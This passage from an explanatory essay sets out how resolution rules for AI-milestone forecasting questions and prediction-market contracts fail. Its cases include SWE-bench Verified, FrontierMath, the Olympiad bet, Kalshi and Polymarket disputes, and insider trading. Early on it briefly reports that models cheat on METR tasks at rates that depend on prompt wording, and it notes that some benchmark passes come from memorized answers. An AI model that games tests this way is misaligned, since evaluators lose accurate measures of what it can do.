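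Adding "the point estimate under METR's standard method" to the question would have settled the first dispute, and adding "even if METR considers it unreliable" would have settled the second. Neither phrase would have made 11.3 hours a good measure of the model. METR thinks the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so two testers could apply the same rule and still get different results. For a question meant as an indicator of dangerous capability, no answer might be better than a precise one that depends on how METR phrased its instructions.

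### OpenAI gives up on a test it had helped to build

SWE-bench Verified measures how well models fix real bugs in open-source software, by running tests on the code they write. OpenAI released it in August 2024, after three experts had independently checked each of 1,699 problems from an older benchmark and OpenAI had kept 500. On 23 February 2026, in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI announced that the benchmark was no longer suitable for measuring progress by the best models.

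Scores had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were the cause. It audited the 138 problems that its model o3 didn't consistently solve. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, had tests that rejected working solutions. Those 82 made up 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved all of the other 418 problems would score 83.6%, not far above the 80.9% that models had already reached.

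A model could still score higher, because some of the faulty tests require details missing from the problem description, and a model's solution may happen to include them. The model may also have seen the published solution in training, which was OpenAI's other reason for dropping the benchmark. To reach 90%, a model would need to pass at least 32 of the 82 faulty problems. So a question about whether an AI would reach 90% might resolve Yes partly because a model had memorized the answers, and forecasters who correctly predicted better programming would get credit for a result that memorization helped produce.

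The question could still have been resolved after OpenAI stopped using the benchmark. Epoch AI still lists it, labeled "Flawed", but Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes tests on only 484 of the 500 problems, with software that Epoch significantly upgraded in the same month as OpenAI's announcement. A model that solves 400 of those 484 problems scores 82.6%, or 80% if the missing 16 count as failures. To avoid an argument, the question would have to name the organization that runs the test and state whether that organization's results still count after the makers have disowned the benchmark.

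A clause that moved the question to "the recommended successor" would have caused other problems. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, whose tasks are longer and more realistic, so the same percentage means something different there. The best models' scores on its public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI has since audited that benchmark as well.

### Kalshi's contract on unsolved mathematics

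Epoch also maintains FrontierMath: Open Problems, a separate collection of problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve. Kalshi has a contract on these problems whose title begins "When will any AI", but the contract is a date ladder, like Kalshi's AGI listings, and has three deadlines.

| Contract | 27 March 2026 | 3 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1 July 2026 | 40¢ | 35¢ |
| Before 1 October 2026 | 71¢ | 72¢ |
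| Before 1 January 2027 | 73¢ | 77¢ |

The March prices come from PredictMarketCap and the June prices from ClearMarket's *Will AI solve another Frontier Math Problem by December 31, 2025?* Both sites copy Kalshi's data. The deadline in ClearMarket's title had passed before Kalshi listed the contract. Traders had put only about $21,000 into all three contracts by June, so the gaps between the prices deserve little weight. Taken literally, the prices imply a 57% chance of a solution between July and September if there was none before, and only 18% in the following three months.

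According to the rule that ClearMarket reproduces, the July contract pays if any AI solves at least one of the open problems after Kalshi issues the contract and before 1 July. An AI had already solved one of the problems, and further solutions to it don't count. That problem was a conjecture by the mathematicians Will Brian and Paul Larson about hypergraphs, which are networks whose links can join more than two points. According to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, the two had been unable to prove it since 2019.

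Excluding the solved problem by name was a good precaution, because otherwise a second model could have repeated the solution and triggered a payout. But the copied rule doesn't name a resolution source or define "solves", and Epoch's problems and labels both changed over the summer.

On 31 July Epoch AI expanded the collection to 50 problems. It removed two whose checking programs couldn't reliably recognize a correct solution, as well as the hypergraph problem, which it decided had never been notable enough. This doesn't affect Kalshi's contract, which covers only new solutions. But a contract on whether AI would have solved two problems in total would have been hard to resolve, because the first one solved, the hypergraph problem, was no longer in the benchmark.

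The expansion raises the chance of a Yes even if AI gets no better. If each problem has an independent 2% chance of being solved by an AI before the deadline, a list of 20 gives a 33% chance of at least one solution and a list of 50 gives 64%. Kalshi's rule doesn't specify whether problems added after the contract began are eligible. A related Manifold question, *Will an AI make a new breakthrough on an unsolved math problem*, has a deadline at the end of 2027 and includes any problem that Epoch later adds to its highest category.

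The next two solutions came from people and AI working together. On 11 August Epoch marked a problem about the Mathieu group M₂₃, an object in algebra, as solved by humans. One of the solvers had said that nobody could draw a sharp line between the human and AI reasoning. Epoch's policy was to credit AI only if it had unambiguously contributed the core ideas.

The next day Epoch marked another problem as solved by AI. The problem was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 grid of plus and minus ones in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. A researcher at Anthropic had announced the discovery and credited three people and Claude, the company's AI model. *New Hadamard matrices* (2026), a blog post about the result, opens with the news that "humans" have found the matrix, but it also quotes the researcher describing the work as "weekend fun" with two other people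 "and of course claude". Epoch called its label provisional and promised to change it if the team reported that people had contributed significantly to the main mathematical ideas.

On 16 September Epoch AI changed its policy by adding a label, "human + AI", for problems that AI was instrumental in solving but didn't solve on its own. It relabeled several problems and suggests treating those with the new label as AI solutions wherever an analysis needs a yes or no. A joint solution in which the AI was essential would have counted as human under the old policy but now counts as AI.

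The matrix came too late for the July contract. If Kalshi accepts Epoch's label, the other two contracts should pay Yes, and since September even a change to "human + AI" would still count as AI under Epoch's suggested division. A trader holding No could argue that Kalshi's rule never mentions Epoch's labels and that the researcher credited three people as well as Claude. The wording "as labeled by Epoch on the deadline, with joint solutions counting as AI" would have left much less room for that argument. Manifold's question avoids it by deferring to Epoch on joint work, but its traders had to accept a new definition of an AI solution more than a year before their deadline.

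### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for school students, is a more stable test. The problems are new each year, but there are always six, set over two days and worth up to 42 points in total. In 2022 the AI researcher Paul Christiano published the terms of a disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky over whether an AI would be able to win gold by the 2025 contest. Christiano put the probability below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%.

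They took the time limits from the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposed competition for AI systems. The Grand Challenge also required developers to make their program open source before the contest began. Yudkowsky refused to include that condition because he was forecasting AI's capabilities, and a company might keep a capable system private.

That mattered in July 2025, when OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that an AI had solved five of the six problems within the time limits and scored 35 points, exactly enough for gold.

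| Possible condition | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-level score within the time limits | Yes | Yes |
| Graded by the Olympiad's own coordinators | Yes | No, by three former medalists |
| Open source before the contest | No | No |

Yudkowsky's side won on the terms they had chosen. Under the open-source condition, a by-date question covering the same contests would have resolved No, and a year-of-arrival question would have stayed open even though everyone agreed the capability existed. If the questions had required official grading instead, Google DeepMind's result would have resolved both.

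If Christiano's forecast had been exactly 8% and Yudkowsky's exactly 16%, the Yes resolution would have put Yudkowsky ahead by ln(0.16 / 0.08) = 0.69 on the logarithmic score. A No resolution would have put Christiano ahead by only ln(0.92 / 0.84) = 0.09.

### Changing tests and late results

The two formats are vulnerable at different times. An open-ended question is exposed for as long as the milestone takes to arrive. Suppose a test changes in some important way once every three years on average, and the milestone takes ten years on average, with both rates constant. The chance that the test changes before the milestone arrives is

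(1/3) / (1/3 + 1/10) = 77%

For a one-year contract, the same rates give a 27% chance that the test changes during the year, before the milestone is reached. The problem is therefore worst for distant milestones, where question writers are also most tempted to leave the date open.

A Manifold question written around the time of FrontierMath's launch shows how quickly such changes can accumulate. *In what year will AI achieve 95% or higher score on the FrontierMath benchmark?* had four traders in a saved copy and was due to close in 2041. A November 2024 version of the dataset had 180 problems, and a February 2025 version had 290. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), it now has 338, with 295 in the base set and 43 in Tier 4.

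Astra's 98% on Tier 4 doesn't clearly resolve that question, because Tier 4 is only an eighth of the benchmark. A model that scored 98% there and 90% on the rest would score 91% overall. That may seem unlikely, since harder problems usually bring lower scores. The question's author would still have to decide whether to combine the tiers, and the benchmark had no Tier 4 when the first traders placed their bets.

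By-date contracts leave less time for the test to change, but a short delay in publication can reverse the payout. METR published its three values for GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026, after OpenAI's communications and legal team reviewed and approved the post. If a contract had required METR to publish an estimate of at least ten hours for that model before 1 July, one more week of review would have changed the answer from Yes to No. A question about the year of publication would have had the same answer either way.

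Checking also takes time. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, Epoch adds an AI's solution to an open problem to its headline total only after a program has accepted it and a mathematician has then confirmed it. If the program accepts a solution on 30 September and the mathematician confirms it on 3 October, "before October" is ambiguous unless the contract specifies which date counts. The three days make almost no difference to a forecaster whose curve covers several years.

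A late correction can also be easier to apply when the question asks what year a milestone will arrive. When Epoch regraded old answers in January 2026, a year-of-arrival question that was still open could have resolved to the date of the original run. If a by-date contract had already paid No, its operator would have had to leave the error in place or take money back from the winners.

A market with a separate share for each year has both weaknesses. It may stay open through several versions of the test, and every 31 December is a deadline separating one year's share from the next. If a lab reaches the milestone in late December and publishes in January, the market needs a rule about which date counts, just as a by-date contract does.

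## Who decides a disputed case, and who can influence the outcome?

When resolution criteria can support two answers, the outcome depends on who applies them. Metaculus leaves the decision to its staff, and Manifold usually leaves it to the user who wrote the question. On Kalshi, a committee of the exchange's board can decide, while a dispute on Polymarket can end in a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency token. A trader who expects a dispute over the wording therefore has to predict the ruling as well as the progress of AI.

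### Kalshi's committee and its regulator

Kalshi normally settles a contract by consulting its resolution source. Under Kalshi's *Position Accountability and Other Rulebook Changes* (2024), an Outcome Review Committee drawn from the board decides outcomes that need review. If data are missing, Kalshi can wait for them or divide the money between the two sides in whatever way it considers fair. The board, chaired by Kalshi's chief executive, can overrule its committees on day-to-day business.

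The exchange has little to gain from either answer. Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark (2025) point out in *SoK* that the winners' money in a prediction market comes from the losers or from a fund with a fixed limit. Kalshi's decisions can still cause anger. In February 2026, after roughly $21.7 million of trading, it halted a contract about Iran because the person it concerned had died. According to DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash*, Kalshi paid everyone the last price before the death, citing an exception in the contract's rules. If that price was 45 cents, a trader who had bought Yes for 20 cents would have received 45 cents instead of the dollar they hoped for.

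On 2 March Kalshi filed an amendment that would add the exception to its general rulebook for any contract whose main subject is a person. The committee can set a different value if it needs to. This rule could cover a contract on whether a particular executive will announce AGI, but presumably not one on the executive's company.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates Kalshi and other American derivatives exchanges. Exchanges can certify their own new contracts as lawful, and the CFTC has generally accepted Kalshi's certifications, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Prediction Markets and Regulation by Non-Enforcement*. Kalshi can also change contracts after certifying them, as its *CFTC Emergency Rule Filing Regarding the Determination of Election Contracts* (2025) did for a group of election contracts.

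However, the regulator can overrule the exchange. On 12 July 2026 Kalshi filed an emergency rule that would have forced the liquidation of some existing customer trades. The CFTC's *Order Staying Emergency Rule Filed by KalshiEX LLC* (2026) suspended the rule and directed Kalshi to fulfill open trades involving Michigan residents. That dispute was about whether trades would stand rather than how a question was resolved, so a trader who thinks Kalshi has misjudged an AI milestone can't assume that the CFTC would review the decision.

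### Polymarket's token vote

Polymarket hands its disputes to UMA, an outside service that settles questions for blockchain applications. Polymarket describes the procedure in its documentation:

1. Someone proposes an outcome and posts a bond, typically $750.
2. For two hours, anyone can object by posting an equal bond. If nobody does, the market resolves as proposed.
3. An objection starts a second round with a new proposal and another chance to object.
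4. A second objection sends the question to UMA's token holders. They debate it online for 24 to 48 hours and then vote for about 48 hours.

A disputed market takes four to six days to resolve. According to the documentation, anyone can make the first proposal, but a copy of one AI contract's details from June 2026 lists "Whitelisted Proposers", so this step may be less open than described.

The bond discourages frivolous objections only in small markets. According to an older Polymarket help page, a proposer who wins the vote receives half of the objector's bond. Such a proposer risks $750 to gain $375, which is worthwhile only if the chance of winning is at least two-thirds. But suppose a trader owns 100,000 No shares and somebody proposes Yes. An objection with even a 5% chance of changing the answer is worth $5,000 to that trader, far more than the bond. Large markets with any ambiguity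 will therefore tend to attract objections.

In small markets, a wrong resolution may go unchallenged because nobody is watching. Polymarket Guide's *The Market Resolution Process*, written to explain how a market on a baseball game resolved wrongly, notes that the system assumes someone is available to object within the two hours.

Rahman and colleagues describe the vote as using "slashing", in which voters who disagree with the result can lose part of their stake. A voter therefore does best by predicting the majority. Usually the easiest way to do that is to look for the truth, but as with reciprocal scoring, an honest voter with an unusual reading of the rules does worse. Votes are also counted by token rather than by person, and a voter may have money on the disputed market.

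A 2025 dispute was over whether the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had worn a suit by the end of June. He went to a NATO summit in a black jacket and matching trousers, which several news organizations called a suit. The market's rules relied on a consensus of credible reporting, but the token holders voted to resolve it as No. They could just as easily disagree with reporters about whether a chief executive has announced AGI.

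Polymarket can influence a vote by publishing "Additional context" after trading has begun. Voters should take this context into account, but it must not change the question's fundamental intent. People in a dispute usually disagree about that intent, so this limit may not restrain Polymarket much.

On Metaculus, forecasters lose only points when a question is decided wrongly, and the staff can resolve a question as Ambiguous if it can't be settled. Manifold's creators can bet on their own questions and then decide them. This would be an obvious conflict of interest if their decisions were final, but moderators and staff can step in. However, they may have little information to judge by when the criteria are vague or the creator has deleted their account.

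### When a company's words are the milestone

Both exchanges have contracts on whether a company announces AGI, so the judge has to decide what counts as an announcement rather than whether a system is AGI.

Kalshi's contract that covers any company has the stricter wording. According to the copy on Solflare, the company must officially announce that it has "achieved, attained, reached, or developed" AGI. Phrases such as "AGI-like", "AGI-level" and "near-AGI" don't qualify. At least two of the listed business news sources must have covered the company's finances or profile, which excludes a firm newly created to win the bet. Kalshi's listed sources for verifying the outcome are 19 news organizations, the US securities regulator's database of company filings, and the company itself.

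ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2026) reproduces Polymarket's contract, which pays if OpenAI or "an official representative" announces by the end of 2026 that the company has created an AGI. Official information from OpenAI is the primary source, but "a consensus of credible reporting will also be used". ClearMarket gives the contract a C for clarity because the contract names several sources and has no rule for conflicts between them. Kalshi also lists its sources without ranking them.

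The two contracts could treat the same statement differently.

| Statement | Kalshi, any company | Polymarket, OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI executive says "we've achieved AGI" on a podcast | Explicit, but perhaps not official | Probably Yes, if the executive is an official representative |
| OpenAI calls a model "AGI-level" | No | Disputable |
| OpenAI says it has "basically" built AGI | Disputable | Disputable |
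| An investor says OpenAI has AGI | No | No, unless OpenAI confirms it |
| The head of a chip supplier says "we've achieved AGI" | Depends on whether "we" is the supplier or the industry | No |
| OpenAI privately declares AGI to a business partner under a contract | Probably No, even if the document leaks | Disputable if many news organizations report it |

A private declaration is especially awkward for Polymarket. Reporters might all agree that OpenAI had told somebody, but voters could reasonably decide that an announcement has to be public. The podcast remark would probably cause the most trouble in practice, because executives give many interviews and the company can say afterward that one of them was speaking loosely.

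Kalshi's separate contract on OpenAI, which Solflare also copies, has none of the exclusions in the contract that covers any company. CFTC's *Designated Contract Market Products* (2024) records that Kalshi certified a contract titled "Will OpenAI claim to have achieved AGI by date?" on 5 January 2024. "Claim" is more accurate than the "achieve" in Solflare's title, because none of these contracts requires the company to be right.

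The "any company" contract is the most exposed to a false claim, because one company's claim is enough. If 500 companies met Kalshi's conditions and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of claiming AGI in a given year, the chance of at least one claim would be 39%. A struggling firm with some press coverage might consider the publicity worth the ridicule. People were still trading both this contract and Polymarket's in early June 2026, so no statement about AGI up to then had been enough to make either pay out. On 3 June, Polymarket's contract stood at 12%, with only $78,000 traded in total.

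### Betting on your employer

An insider can profit from knowing only the date of an announcement. OpenAI fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets, including Polymarket. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes a *Wired* report that OpenAI executive Fidji Simo told staff about the dismissal in early 2026. Company policy forbids employees from using confidential information for personal gain, and a spokesperson confirmed that this includes prediction markets. OpenAI did not identify the employee or the trades.

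*Wired* also reported an analysis by the data company Unusual Whales, which flagged 77 positions in 60 Polymarket accounts as suspected insider trades on OpenAI events since March 2023. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 new accounts bet a total of $309,486 on the correct outcome. Two days after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, a new account bet that he would return as chief executive, made over $16,000, and never traded again.

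This is suspicious, and the browser bets are hard to explain as luck, but it isn't proof. Unusual Whales chose accounts partly for being new and making large bets, and a much-discussed launch also attracts new customers with no inside information. It would help to know how many new accounts bet large sums on the wrong outcome.

On 27 May 2026, American prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a software engineer at Google, with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering, and the CFTC filed a civil complaint. The evidence includes records of what he looked up at work. According to *Prediction Market “Insider Trading” Revisited* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, Spagnuolo allegedly used an internal tool to see Google's unpublished list of the year's top searches and spent about $2.75 million on some 25 Polymarket contracts, for a profit of about $1.2 million. He allegedly first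 backed Kendrick Lamar as the most-searched person, then switched to the singer d4vd after the internal data changed. Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026) describes the case as the first of its kind against an employee of a public company. A month earlier, prosecutors had charged an American soldier with trading on classified information.

The law behind the charges is not fully settled. In 2025 an appeals court threw out the wire-fraud conviction of a former executive at OpenSea, a digital-art marketplace, holding that confidential business information counts as property only if it has independent economic value to the business. The complaint against Spagnuolo therefore stresses how valuable the search list is and how carefully Google protects it. Google's own statement may not help the prosecution. Broadband Breakfast's *Google Employee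 Accused of Insider Trading on Polymarket* reports that a spokesperson called the bets a serious breach of policy but also said the tool was "available to all employees".

Commodities fraud doesn't require the information to be property, but the CFTC has to establish that the Polymarket contracts were swaps, a type of derivative. Sidley thinks this may be harder for bets on a list of popular searches than for the soldier's bets on the removal of Venezuela's president, an event that could have affected oil prices. By that reasoning, bets on the launch of a major AI model might be easier to prosecute, since a launch can move the share prices of several companies.

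Exchanges also police their own customers. Pollard (2026) reports that Kalshi caught a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast trading about $4,000 on MrBeast's videos with "near-perfect" success, and that the employer fired the editor. Kalshi's AGI contract bars trading by anyone with material non-public information and by employees of its listed sources. Since "company" is on that list, the ban seems to cover the staff of whichever company makes the announcement. Sidley reports that in June 2026 a leading platform said it would make some users verify their employer before trading in markets with a high risk of insider trading.

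Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* points out that Polymarket and Kalshi have courted people with inside information because their bets supply a "signal". This benefits people who only read the price, because it becomes accurate sooner. But the insider's profit comes from other traders, who may leave a market once they realize they are betting against an insider. That would leave less money to attract people with useful public knowledge about AI.

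### Choosing the date, or faking the evidence

Some insiders can decide when the event happens. Suppose a company plans to announce a milestone in December 2027, and Yes costs 50 cents on "before 1 January 2028" and 60 cents on "before 1 January 2029". An executive who can postpone the announcement until January buys No on the first contract and Yes on the second for 110 cents, and receives 200. In a market with one share per year, the 2028 share would cost about 10 cents and pay 100. The profit is about 90 cents either way, but the yearly share requires less than a tenth of the money, so the yearly format gives more leverage to someone who can move an announcement by a few days.

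The company is unlikely to postpone an announcement because of a bet. A market with $78,000 of trading is too small to matter to OpenAI, though it could tempt an employee with a say over the schedule. Companies choose their dates for much larger reasons, such as raising money or upstaging a competitor, and traders on both sides have to guess those reasons. CFTC's *Designated Contract Market Products* (2025) lists a Kalshi contract on whether OpenAI will "release a model named GPT6" before a given date. OpenAI controls both the date and the name. It then called its model GPT-6 Astra, which most people would accept as GPT-6, but it could just as easily have dropped the number.

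People with no control over an event can try to fool the traders. In October 2024 Polymarket had a $44 million market on whom an HBO documentary would identify as the inventor of Bitcoin. Rahman and colleagues found that somebody circulated a fake leaked email and fake closing credits, and that a long-dormant social media account posted a false claim about the film. None of these moved prices much, while true evidence generally did. But the market had a lot of money in it and many people checking the evidence. A forged announcement of AGI might work better in a small market, especially if it appeared during the two hours for objections.

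### The statement that Manifold traders saw coming

A Manifold market nearly revealed a public warning about AI early. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety was collecting signatures from prominent researchers and executives for a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. On 20 May a user who knew about the plan opened three markets on whether another well-known statement on AI risk would appear by the end of May, June or July.

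Traders who didn't know about the statement quickly pushed the May market from 50% to 10%. People who knew about it then began to buy. One of them had seen the text, the signatories and the release date, and told two others on 23 May. A few agreed not to buy above 55%, so that they could keep buying cheap shares without revealing what they knew. Several flooded the comments with jokes, and some traders concluded that the jokes were the only reason the price was high.

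The Center asked the market's creator to delete it. He sold his shares and asked Manifold to delete the market, but Manifold had no policy of deleting markets to protect secrets. So he removed the market from public listings, hid comments and changed his username, which made people more curious.

Because the markets had three different deadlines, outsiders could work out that the statement existed and roughly when it was coming. One of Manifold's best traders noticed that a suspected insider was buying at up to 90% in the June and July markets but mostly stopped at 30% to 40% in the May market. The trader inferred that the statement was real but its date was uncertain, gave May a 55% chance, and bet against May and for the later months. The statement came out on 30 May, and the trader lost heavily on the May market.

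Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, said afterward that an early leak could have left the Center without a press release, and that the market posed an unnecessary risk. Manifold apologized for the stress but didn't commit to deleting such markets in future. Learning the information a week early had little value to anyone, and the traders were risking only play money. Early warning of a model release or a safety incident might be more useful to the public, and insiders might have more to lose.

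One of the signatories had heard when the statement would appear and stayed up for it. Once it was visible on the Center's website, she bought until the price rose from 59% to 92%. This was 24 minutes before the Center announced the statement on Twitter. She traded on public information, so a ban on trading with secret information would need to cover advance knowledge of when information will be published.

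### A council of AI researchers

In 2019 Jacob Lagerros and Ben Goldhaber, who ran a small forecasting organization called Parallel, proposed a different kind of judge. Their AI Forecasting Resolution Council would consist of researchers who voted on questions that no published source could settle. They had four kinds in mind:

- **Tests that nobody has run.** Could the AI of 2020 have learned superhuman play at the board game Othello by playing only against itself, if anyone had bothered to try?
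- **Replacement benchmarks.** If researchers move to a new test, does a score on it match the old threshold?
- **Disputed terms.** What counts as "hard-coded domain knowledge"?
- **Value judgments.** How promising does a particular line of research look?

The council was to start with at least five members and perhaps grow to 20 or more. Each member needed a technical background in AI, at least as a doctoral student, and the group was to represent a range of organizations and fields. Members would meet about once a quarter, spend around three hours on each batch of questions, and decide yes/no questions by majority vote without having to give reasons. Any forecasting project could submit a question, in the exact wording its forecasters had seen. The council's decisions would become precedents in the AI Forecasting Dictionary, a shared set of definitions.

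The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative funded the project, and the council launched as a trial with a first round of about a year. It doesn't seem to have become permanent. The long list of AI safety questions that Open Philanthropy later commissioned includes another proposal for a "resolution council".

A council like this could have helped with the Metaculus question on weakly general AI. The Loebner Prize will not return, but five researchers could read the transcripts of a similar test and decide whether a model would have won the silver prize. They could also have decided which of GPT-6 Astra's two scores applied to a question that didn't specify a harness.

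Voting corrects some individual mistakes. If five judges are each right 80% of the time, independently of each other, the majority is right 94% of the time. The advantage disappears if they all make the same mistake, as people who work in one field and read the same papers may well do. Many of the best-qualified judges also work for the companies whose systems they would be judging.

Even a 6% error rate can distort forecasts of unlikely milestones. If a milestone has a 2% chance of arriving and the council errs 6% of the time whether or not it arrives, the chance of a Yes verdict is 0.02 × 0.94 + 0.98 × 0.06, or about 8%. A forecaster who gave 8% would mostly be predicting the council's mistakes. In practice, judges should do much better when a milestone is nowhere near arriving, so the distortion would be smaller. It would be largest in the borderline cases that a council exists to decide.

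Some Polymarket contracts on the price of Bitcoin avoid this by using a fixed formula and a single data feed, so the same data always give the same answer and there is no vote. Kalshi came close to this for AI in March 2025, when, according to the CFTC's register, it certified a contract on whether any model would score above a stated number on ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-3. But the people who run an AI benchmark still choose the problems, the software and when to publish. They also know the score before anyone else, so a ban on insiders has to include them.

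For a benchmark score due within a year, the mechanical source is better because the test has little time to change and traders can check the number themselves. Expert judgment, despite its errors, is better when nobody could otherwise resolve the question. It is easiest to arrange for a by-date question, because council members can promise in advance to meet soon after the deadline. The Metaculus question can stay open until 2200, so a council with a one-year term cannot promise to be available when it needs resolving.

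## What must a resolution rule for an AI milestone specify?

Lagerros and Goldhaber, who proposed the resolution council, also tried to write questions that would rarely need one. They released a free database of 76 questions about AI progress with *How to write good AI forecasting questions + Question Database* and described the mistakes they had found in earlier questions, including their own.

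### Six ways for a question to fail

*Best practices for question writing* begins by discussing ambiguous terms, such as "AGI" and "hardcoded knowledge". Ordinary words can also be ambiguous. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell an item made mainly of cultured meat for less than $100. As the deadline approached, it was unclear what "regularly sells" meant or what counted as a restaurant, and an arbiter had to settle the bet.

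A rule with clear terms can also fail to cover a scenario. Suppose a question resolves Yes if a reputable journal article finds that commercial speech recognition makes fewer errors than people do. The rule would not cover an article that found the software did better in business meetings but worse almost everywhere else.

Sometimes an event satisfies a question's wording but not its purpose. One question, adapted from a forecasting tournament, asked whether anyone would be killed in an incident in the disputed South China Sea by 2018. Its author presumably had a conflict between rival countries in mind, but a warship accidentally running over a fishing boat could have resolved it Yes. Similarly, a question about whether the American government will "nationalize an AI lab" could resolve Yes if the government took over Ford to rescue its car factories, because Ford also did research on self-driving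 cars.

The answer may also depend mostly on a cause unrelated to AI capability. One question asked when an AI would play the video game Angry Birds better than any human without hard-coded knowledge. Few people were interested in the annual competition, and its results had got worse over the years. So a forecaster had to guess whether any capable lab would enter, and could ignore how hard the game was for an AI.

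A badly chosen threshold can make a question useless even if everything else is right. Nobody would learn anything from asking whether the world will spend less than $100 trillion on AI research in a year. A threshold of 100% is also risky. Machines might be able to do 99.999% of jobs decades before they can do all of them, because some obscure job, such as Lagerros and Goldhaber's example of underwater basket weaving, is unusually hard to automate.

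The last failure is a question that rewards people for misreporting their beliefs, as questions about the end of the world do.

### What a clairvoyant could answer

Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend a test from decision analysis. The writer imagines giving the question to a clairvoyant who can see the whole future but can't ask what the writer meant. If the clairvoyant couldn't say definitively whether the criteria had been met, the question needs more work. "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" fails because the clairvoyant could see everything the AI ever did and still not know which behaviors counted as such a goal.

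The clairvoyance test catches ambiguous terms and missing scenarios, but does little to catch the other four failures. A clairvoyant would have no difficulty with the warship and the fishing boat, for example. The test also doesn't check whether a judge could find out what happened. "Will any AI company have a model that can design a new virus by 2029?" might pass with enough definitions, but a judge might be unable to resolve it if the company kept the model secret. Metaculus therefore normally rejects questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve.

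### A shared dictionary

Writing good definitions takes hours, and forecasting projects kept repeating the work. Lagerros and Goldhaber's AI Forecasting Dictionary was meant to let them share definitions. Each entry has a definition followed by examples and non-examples. For instance, a job is "automatable" if a machine can outperform the median employee with up to six months of training, at no more than 10,000 times that employee's cost. As of 2019, the dictionary listed elevator operator as an example, and ambulance driver and epidemiologist as non-examples.

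Definitions improve over time, so a forecaster needs to know which one applied when they made their forecast. Under the dictionary's *Guidelines*, every release has a version number, as in software, and a question's author can add a tag such as "ai-dict-v2" to fix the definitions. If the tag has no number, the latest stable release applies, and forecasters take the risk that a term will change. An author who departs from the dictionary marks the term with "^". The *Guidelines* also recommend linking to archived copies of web pages, so that a judge can see what forecasters saw.

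A shared definition prevents disputes between people who read it, but it can still mislead everyone else. Under the dictionary's definition, a job whose median employee costs $50,000 a year counts as automatable even when the machine costs $500 million, so a headline about "automatable jobs" would give most readers the wrong idea. The dictionary was still in beta at version 0.3.0 when its makers announced it. It covers only terms, so a question writer still has to decide how the test works, who runs it and when to give up.

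### Thirteen things to settle in advance

The following list turns these failures, and the disputes over real benchmarks and contracts, into decisions for a question writer.

| The rule must fix | What people could otherwise dispute |
|---|---|
| System | Whether ten models working together count as one AI |
| Test version | Whether a score on a corrected version counts |
| Threshold | Whether "above 75%" includes exactly 75% |
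| Number of attempts | Whether the best of ten runs counts |
| Compute and tools | Whether a result that cost $50 million counts, or one that relied on web searches |
| Human help | Whether an engineer can put the system back on track halfway through |
| Contamination | Whether a system can pass with answers it saw in training |
| Public or internal models | Whether a model that only its developer can use counts |
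| Date that counts | Which year applies if a lab achieves the result in December, announces it in January and has it verified in March |
| Resolution source | Whose report of the score is final |
| Substitute source | Who takes over if that source closes |
| Decider | Who chooses between two readings of the rule |
| Void conditions | When to give up, and how to divide the money |

Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* sets defaults for some of these. Metaculus assumes that a question is about the true answer rather than a named source's statement, unless its author stresses otherwise, and it wants authors to list fallback sources. The checklist also calls for absolute dates, since "in the next 100 years" is hard to interpret a decade later, and usually for inflation adjustment if a question about money runs for ten years or more.

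The checklist also advises against questions that depend on someone using particular words, unless those words are formal or well defined. Public figures under pressure often choose vague words. By that standard, most contracts on whether a company will announce AGI are based on poor questions.

### One milestone, written out

Suppose a question writer wants to know when AI will be able to do a month of research without help. The text below is an invented rule for that milestone. "The Organizer" is an imaginary nonprofit that runs the test.

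1. The test is Research Set 1.0, which contains 20 unpublished research projects in machine learning. The Organizer has paid a researcher with a doctorate to complete each one, and the work took between 120 and 200 hours. Scores on later versions don't count.
2. A system is one model, or a fixed combination of models and software, that its developer registers with the Organizer before an official run. The public doesn't need to have access to it.
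3. The system submits one report on each project. Three outside researchers grade the report by a standard that the Organizer wrote before the run. The system passes the project if at least two of them approve.
4. A system qualifies if it passes at least 75% of the projects. Each system gets one run, and each developer can register two systems a year.
5. The system has 30 days and $20,000 of computation per project, at public prices and in January 2027 dollars. It can use the internet and any software.
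6. A project counts as failed if a person does any of the work on it during the run, or if the system has seen the grading standard or the original researcher's report. Staff can restart machines that crash.
7. If the Organizer finds that nobody could complete a project as written, it removes the project, and the 75% applies to the rest.
8. The date of arrival is the earliest day, in Coordinated Universal Time, on which a system that qualifies submitted its last report. After each run, the Organizer has 180 days to correct the grades and publish the result in its public register. Later corrections don't count.
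9. The register determines whether a system has qualified. If the Organizer closes, a named university with a sealed copy of the projects takes over. Developers' own tests don't count.
10. Three named judges, who can't trade the contract or work for an AI developer, settle disputes by majority vote. They follow the wording where it is clear. Where it supports two readings, they choose the one that better serves the purpose, which is to find out when AI can do a month of research without human help.
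11. The contract is void if fewer than 15 projects remain, or if nobody can run the test for six months in a row. All open contracts then pay their average price over the 30 days before the problem began. If the contract has several shares of which only one can win, the exchange scales these payments to add up to a dollar.

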